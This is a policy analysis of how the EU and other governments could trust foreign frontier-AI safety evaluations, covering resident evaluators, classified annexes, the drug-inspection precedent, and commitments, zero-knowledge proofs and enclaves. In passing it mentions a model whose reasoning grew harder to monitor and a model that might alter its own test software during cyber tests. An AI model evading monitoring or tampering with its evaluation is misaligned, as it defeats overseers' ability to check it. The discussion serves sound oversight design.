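Hungary wants governments to choose the evaluators. In October it published an informal paper that proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that these experts could join a developer during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a model they judged too risky. According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which relays a Politico report, the paper would require the presence of independent evaluators. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that Hungary wants them vetted and security-cleared in advance. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister responsible for technology, told the news agency MTI that companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

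An evaluator of this kind could see unreleased models, internal test results and perhaps staff disagreements about what the results mean. Her government would get her conclusion and whatever information the developer let her share. It would trust her verdict because it had chosen her, which is simpler than learning to trust a foreign institute.

An assessor can learn much more about a developer if she stays for months. On a two-week visit, she sees mostly what the developer has prepared for her. A resident assessor can notice in the third month that somebody has switched off a filter, and she may learn from a later incident that her own earlier verdict was wrong. The proposed AI Assurance Levels similarly distinguish between short and continuous audits. But her government would benefit from such discoveries only if her contract let her report them without the company's permission.

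Martino Lena doubts that having evaluators on site is enough, because they may just apply the developer's definitions. When GPT-6 Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it preferred overestimating the model to missing an ability. She finds this defensible, but the system card does not identify it as a value judgement rather than a technical necessity. The same card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Having more experts on site could not have settled whether that was acceptable.

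She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which developers make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after its release. Developers would record their own decisions at each step and the principles behind them. This would work well with resident evaluators, who could report on the same list of decisions at every company. Developers would give reasons more than technical detail, so they could fill in most of the list without exposing a dangerous task or a trade secret.

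Nationality is the harder problem for Europe. Under the American export order of June 2026, a Hungarian evaluator based at Anthropic would, like the company's own foreign employees, have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Her security clearance would not have given her access to American classified files either.

The EU also has very few frontier developers, so the team would have to do much of its work in the United States, where the EU cannot enforce a decision to stop a training run. The EU could threaten to close the European market, and a company might either comply or leave. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, seemed to expect such resistance. She said that some parts of the world may regard AI safety as their own business and not Europe's, but that she disagrees.

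### A public certificate with a classified annex

Governments could split the assessment into two documents. The public certificate would state the model and version, the wording of the threshold, the verdict, how much effort the testers made and their main doubts. A classified annex would contain the results on secret tasks and enough detail about those tasks to interpret the results. A few named officials with the right clearances in the recognising state would read the annex in a secure room and tell their government whether it supports the certificate.

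The recognising state would rely on its own readers, who see the evidence for each model, whereas peer inspectors see only how an institute works in general. The EU already has part of the legal basis in its agreement with the United States on protecting classified information.

An official who has tested models might well spot a false verdict. She could see that the testers stopped while the scores were still rising, or that the model failed because a tool was broken, as happened in the joint cyber tests of 2025, and ask for the test to be repeated. But she couldn't show the file to a virologist at a university, and few people have both a clearance and experience of testing frontier models. With only two or three readers, a subtle mistake could easily go unnoticed.

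The design is weakest when the readers are not convinced. If they advise their government to reject the certificate, others could infer something about the classified results from the rejection, and the assessing state may object even to that. The developer would want reasons that nobody could give it, and European judges will not uphold a measure on evidence they have not seen. The two governments could agree in advance on neutral wording for declining a certificate, which readers would also use for routine reasons such as a missing document. This would protect the secret but leave the public unsure whether there was a problem.

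### How drug regulators came to exchange full reports

The agreement on drug inspections combines a check on the foreign authority with access to its evidence. An American inspector's report on a factory may describe how the company makes its product. The two sides had exchanged confidential information since 2003, but the FDA could not share trade secrets without the company's consent. European officials therefore sometimes received reports with parts missing, similar to redacted safety assessments.

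Congress removed this obstacle in 2012 by allowing the FDA to give trade secrets from inspections to a foreign government, provided that the United States had first certified that government's legal authority and proven ability to protect them. In August 2017 the EU and the FDA signed a confidentiality commitment on this basis, which allowed them to exchange complete inspection reports.

The FDA began observing European audits in 2014, recognized the inspectorates of eight EU member states on 1 November 2017, and recognized the last of the then 28 in July 2019. The successful attempt took about five years.

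European authorities now usually accept the result of an American inspection without examining the evidence. They can ask for the report if they have doubts, and either side may still send its own inspectors. Regulators can work with results alone because they know they could see more. Under a similar AI agreement, countries could send the certificate routinely and open the annex only on request, which would keep the number of people who handle classified files small.

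Agencies could probably share company secrets in AI assessments in the same way, with the developers' consent or under a law like that of 2012. A drug company that gives up some confidentiality avoids a second inspection, and a developer that wants to avoid a second round of tests has the same interest. The precedent is a much weaker guide to sharing state secrets, because the FDA had none at stake. An agency that shares a classified cyber task risks losing an attack it may still use and gains little in return.

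The staged approach would also suit AI, since Washington could begin with the institutes it trusts most. Britain's would presumably come first. The EU would have only one candidate, the AI Office, so it could not build confidence by starting with its strongest member states, as it did with medicines.

### One model under inspection and annex combined

Suppose an American developer wants to sell a new model in the EU in 2028. European inspectors visited CAISSI the year before. CAISSI has tested the model for cyberattack and for biological and nuclear weapons, and found it below the threshold in all three. It publishes a certificate and sends an annex to three cleared Commission officials. This scenario is more favorable to the American side than the situation in late 2026, when CAISSI was not publishing and the NSA made the decision on cyberattack.

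The AI Office would start by comparing the certificate with the developer's model report. If CAISSI tested a version from March and the developer is selling one from May with a new tool attached, the Office can demand an explanation under Article 91 of the AI Act.

The Office would then turn to the inspectors' report. If CAISSI found 27 of 30 planted abilities and all three misses were in biology, the overall catch rate is probably between 73% and 98%, and the Office has a reason to trust the cyber verdict more than the biological one.

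The three officials find in the annex that the model failed the cyber tasks by a wide margin but came close to the threshold in biology. If the agreement allows it, they tell the Office that the annex supports the certificate, with reservations about biology.

The Office can now direct its own testing to the weakest part of the verdict. It has hired a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, which announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For cyberattack risks, the Office can use a second consortium. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists its members as two consulting firms and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, and says their work includes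 assessments on demand. In the example, the Office would ask FAR.AI's consortium to test the model and save the cyber consortium for another one.

| Question | Could the EU answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the model on sale in Europe the one CAISSI tested? | Yes, from the certificate and the developer's documents |
| How long did the testers try? | Yes, from the certificate |
| How often does CAISSI miss a dangerous ability? | Roughly, from the inspection |
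| How close did the model come on the classified cyber tasks? | Three officials could, from the annex |
| Do the safeguards hold in Greek or Hungarian? | Only by testing them itself |
| Does the model manipulate its users? | Only by testing it itself, since CAISSI did not |
| How close did the model come to helping with a nuclear weapon? | No, because the annex could not include Restricted Data |
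| Did someone in Washington drop an awkward result? | No |

The last question would probably worry a suspicious government most. The inspection shows that CAISSI can find dangerous abilities, and the annex shows what its staff wrote down, but an official could have stopped a line of testing before anyone wrote it up. CAISSI could give the three readers a dated list of every test run, without the contents, so that they could look for runs missing from the annex. Hardware and cryptographic tools might make the list hard to alter, but they would not help if the official had prevented the run.

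The Office would also need the model itself to check a doubtful verdict, and how long it waits may depend on the developer. ENISA waited about a week for GPT-6 Astra and, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, five months for a Mythos model. European testers might therefore discover a false verdict on a model like Astra within weeks, but they could be relying on the American verdict on a model like Mythos 5 until the model's successor came out. Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. It would be worth having even if the EU accepted most American certificates, because CAISSI would know that someone might repeat its tests.

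## Technical methods for checking a test without seeing it

Under a classified annex or during an inspector's visit, someone from the recognising state still sees part of the secret evidence. Cryptographers have worked on the harder problem of checking a claim about a secret when nobody on the other side may see it at all. Arms-control researchers faced this problem with nuclear warheads.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

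Past nuclear treaties limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, negotiators have not yet addressed how to verify the warheads themselves, partly because an inspection might expose classified information. A country that promised to dismantle 500 warheads could deliver 500 empty casings, and an inspector who measured closely enough to tell the difference would also learn how a real warhead is built.

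The older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, keeps the measurement hidden in its electronics and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that the inspectors have built in a way to read the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) call these risks snooping and tampering in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, and propose a method that avoids measuring the secret.

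To illustrate the method, suppose a host claims that two cups hold the same number of marbles but won't say how many. Each holds 37. She secretly prepares two bags of 63 marbles each. The inspector decides which bag to empty into which cup, then counts 100 marbles in each. He learns that the cups held equal numbers but not that the number was 37, because an honest host would always prepare the bags to bring the total to 100, whatever number the cups held.

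Suppose instead that the second cup holds only 30. The host can prepare one bag of 63 and one of 70, but half of the time the inspector will pair them with the wrong cups and notice the mismatch. If they repeat the game five times with fresh bags, the host has a 1 in 32 (2⁵) chance of going undetected, or about 3%.

With warheads, one cup stands for a reference warhead, or template, and the other for the item under inspection. The host loads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the template's neutron image, and the inspector chooses which set to use on which object. If the objects match, each image and its negative add up to a uniform count that reveals nothing. Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The 2014 paper relied on simulations, but two years later Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues compared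 real test objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

This method only shows that two objects match. The inspectors still need a reason to believe that the template is a real warhead, for example because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. AI testers have no such template, because there is no model that everyone agrees is safe. They can still use the idea to answer a narrower question, such as whether the model on sale is the one an institute tested.

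### Fixing a secret test in advance

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, like a sealed envelope. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could use one when it tests a model with tasks that the EU AI Office may not read.

1. CAISSI puts the tasks, the grading rules and the threshold into one file, T, and picks a long random number, r.
2. It applies a hash function, H, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and sends the Office the result, c = H(r, T).
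3. It tests the model and reports the verdict.
4. Later, it shows r and T to someone the Office trusts, who calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with c.

If CAISSI changes even a comma in T, the fingerprint changes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The random number stops the Office from guessing the contents of a short file and checking each guess against c.

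Testers who get an awkward score may be tempted to drop a few tasks or move the threshold. A cryptographic commitment made before testing would expose such changes, and it takes only moments to compute. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, also suggest using the hash of a private benchmark when comparing two models, so that readers know both were given the same test. They caution that results on an unseen benchmark are "information-free in a vacuum".

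CAISI could commit to ten test sets and later reveal only the most flattering, so the Office would have to insist on one commitment per model. CAISI would also have to reveal the test eventually, which is feasible for an obsolete cyber task but hardly for a nuclear one.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a similar prototype from arms-control research, which uses cryptographic commitments to track warheads under a treaty. It combines hash functions, including the Russian GOST standard, so that neither side has to rely on the other's cryptography alone. The prototype has so far run only in simulation.

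### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). For an AI test, the statement would be that the model with a certain fingerprint gave certain answers to certain questions. Someone who holds the model's weights runs the test and computes the proof, and anyone can then check the proof without the weights.

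South and colleagues built a general tool for proving a model's test score without revealing its weights. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and translates the model's arithmetic into a long list of conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy, then proves each answer separately and bundles the proofs into a certified score. One proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key for a language model with 250,000 parameters, which was tiny even then. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it writes.

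Newer systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a March paper, includes a comparison in which zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, excluding about half an hour to fingerprint the weights. The figures in *Sable* (2026), published in November, work out to roughly 0.02 seconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, but the system does not yet hide the weights. Speed still depends heavily on software and hardware. On ordinary processors, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported almost nine minutes for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on a 16-token text.

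These figures allow a rough estimate for a frontier test. *Sable* cites another system, FlashProve, which does hide the weights and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token on one advanced chip. Suppose a frontier model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, an invented figure because developers rarely publish the real one. The proving time is then:

0.56 × 10⁻¹² seconds × 10¹¹ parameters × number of tokens

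Proofs for a test with 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each would take about 16 hours. Proofs for one attempt at UK AISI's simulated company network, using the full budget of 100 million tokens, would take about 65 days. The second figure is probably far too low, because FlashProve worked with texts of 1,024 tokens and longer texts take more computation per token. A developer can divide the work among many chips, so proofs for question-and-answer tests look affordable, but proofs for long agent runs would be very expensive.

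Some methods require less computation but hide less. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one in which the developer commits to the whole calculation within milliseconds and opens only parts of it for checking, but each check reveals some of the weights.

Another obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs on secret tests is that whoever computes the proof needs both the weights and the questions. A developer that proved its own score would therefore have to see the tasks. The proofs suit an institute that already has the weights and the questions and wants to convince a foreign government that it has reported the score correctly. The NSA could in principle do this for one of its cyber tests, but only if a developer gave it a copy of the weights.

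### Running a secret test on a secret model

If the developer and the tester want to keep secrets from each other as well, they can use a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the machine's owner cannot read it. When the enclave starts, the chip makes a hash of the software and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks that the hash matches the software it agreed to, then sends its encrypted weights or tasks. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

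*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPUs. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from working without a GPU, as the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a similar drop in performance could hide an ability that the public version has.

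Enclaves with GPUs have since removed much of this handicap. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips, and the paper reports no measurement of its own.

UK AISI and Anthropic staff tried such an enclave in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the British tasks. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and computing took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

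On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects including weapons, cyberattack and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the testers could not see the weights.

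The Singaporean test may be the closest so far to what a recognising state needs, because a government institute ran a secret test on a foreign company's proprietary model. But the model was small enough to fit on a single GPU. Larger models need clusters of protected chips, which Trask, Messing and colleagues call the next milestone.

They also disclose the security gaps. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild an exact copy of the operating system to confirm what it contained. A Google service signed and verified the report on the enclave, so Google supplied the model, the cloud and the confirmation that the cloud was secure. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the setup, but a government that distrusted Google or the American government might not accept it.

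Researchers have also broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list attacks that infer secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory (CipherLeaks), disturb the protected software with malicious interrupts (Heckler), or mislead the processor about its memory (BadRAM). Users can reject hardware and software versions with known weaknesses, but this doesn't protect against unpublished attacks. An intelligence agency that has the machine in its own building could put more effort into finding such an attack than most academics can.

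An enclave is an information barrier for computers, with the same risks of snooping and tampering. If CAISSI hosts the machine, the AI Office has to consider that someone might forge the result, and if the Commission hosts it, the NSA has to consider that someone might extract the tasks. Trask, Messing and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the cloud provider will not collude. A European government might find this assumption less reassuring when both companies are American and therefore under the same government.

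Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each side can choose which signature to trust. This makes a forged result less convincing but a leak more likely, since breaching any one enclave exposes everything. The trade-off may be worthwhile for jailbreak prompts, but hardly for classified tasks.

Two sides that trust the same third party may not need an enclave. In July 2026 NIST opened a programme in which it keeps the test data and developers submit their models to it, initially for tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, which could help with partners who would not give NIST their data.

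### What a proven result leaves open

Any of these tools can certify a bad test. South and colleagues write that a certified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Singapore's first mathematics score in the network's 2024 pilot was six points too low, but it could still have come with a valid proof. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that even a well-run test may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

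Strong elicitation is especially hard to certify. Testers can commit to their prompts, number of attempts and token budget, and a proof can show that they kept those commitments, but not that their technique was good. An enclave may even make elicitation worse. Skilled testers change their approach as they read the transcripts, but in the OpenMined system both sides have to approve the code before it runs. If the enclave releases only a total score, nobody will notice a broken tool.

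The company might also sell a different model from the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues would run the public version in an enclave too, and the enclave would sign each answer. South and colleagues' scheme lets a user challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the published hash. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice, rounding and deliberate randomness in a model's answers make it harder to match an answer to a model.

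A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters around them. For example, checking the weights would not have revealed the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The hash would also have to cover filters, tools and standing instructions. It would then change whenever the developer adjusted any of them, so the two governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

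These methods hardly fit some of the most informative tests. In an agent test, a zero-knowledge proof covers the model's calculations but not the simulated network's replies, unless someone proves those too. An enclave could contain the whole network, but both sides would then have much more software to inspect. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because if a model altered its test software, the software would no longer match the hash and the run would stop. But the chip measures software as it loads, so it might miss a later change.

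Human judgement is even harder to check. When biologists rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, an enclave could have signed the transcripts they read, but it could not have certified that their ratings were sensible. In a trial where volunteers use a model in a laboratory, most of the important activity happens away from any computer, so an enclave could not verify it.

### Which kinds of distrust the tools could remove

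| Suspicion | Tool that would help | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The testers changed the tasks or threshold after seeing the scores | Commitment | A trusted person opens it later |
| The testers misreported the score | Zero-knowledge proof or enclave | A computer can do the grading |
| The developer read the tasks | Enclave | Secure hardware and code that both sides can inspect |
| The tester's country copied the model | Enclave | The same |
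| The company sells a different model | Zero-knowledge challenges, or an enclave in daily use | Checks continue after release and cover the filters |
| An official stopped an awkward test before it began | None | |
| The testers' methods are weak | None | |

In the British case, UK AISI could have tested Mythos 5.1 through an enclave in the United States without receiving the weights or showing Anthropic its private tasks. That would have addressed a fear of theft, but not the White House's reported wish to secure American systems first. An export order like the one in June would probably apply to an enclave too.

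The tools seem more useful to the EU AI Office. If the Office tested a model in an enclave, the developer would have less reason to fear theft, and the Office would not have to rely on the developer to switch off its own logging. National agencies might then be more willing to lend the Office a sensitive test, as long as someone other than the developer ran the cloud and verified the hardware.
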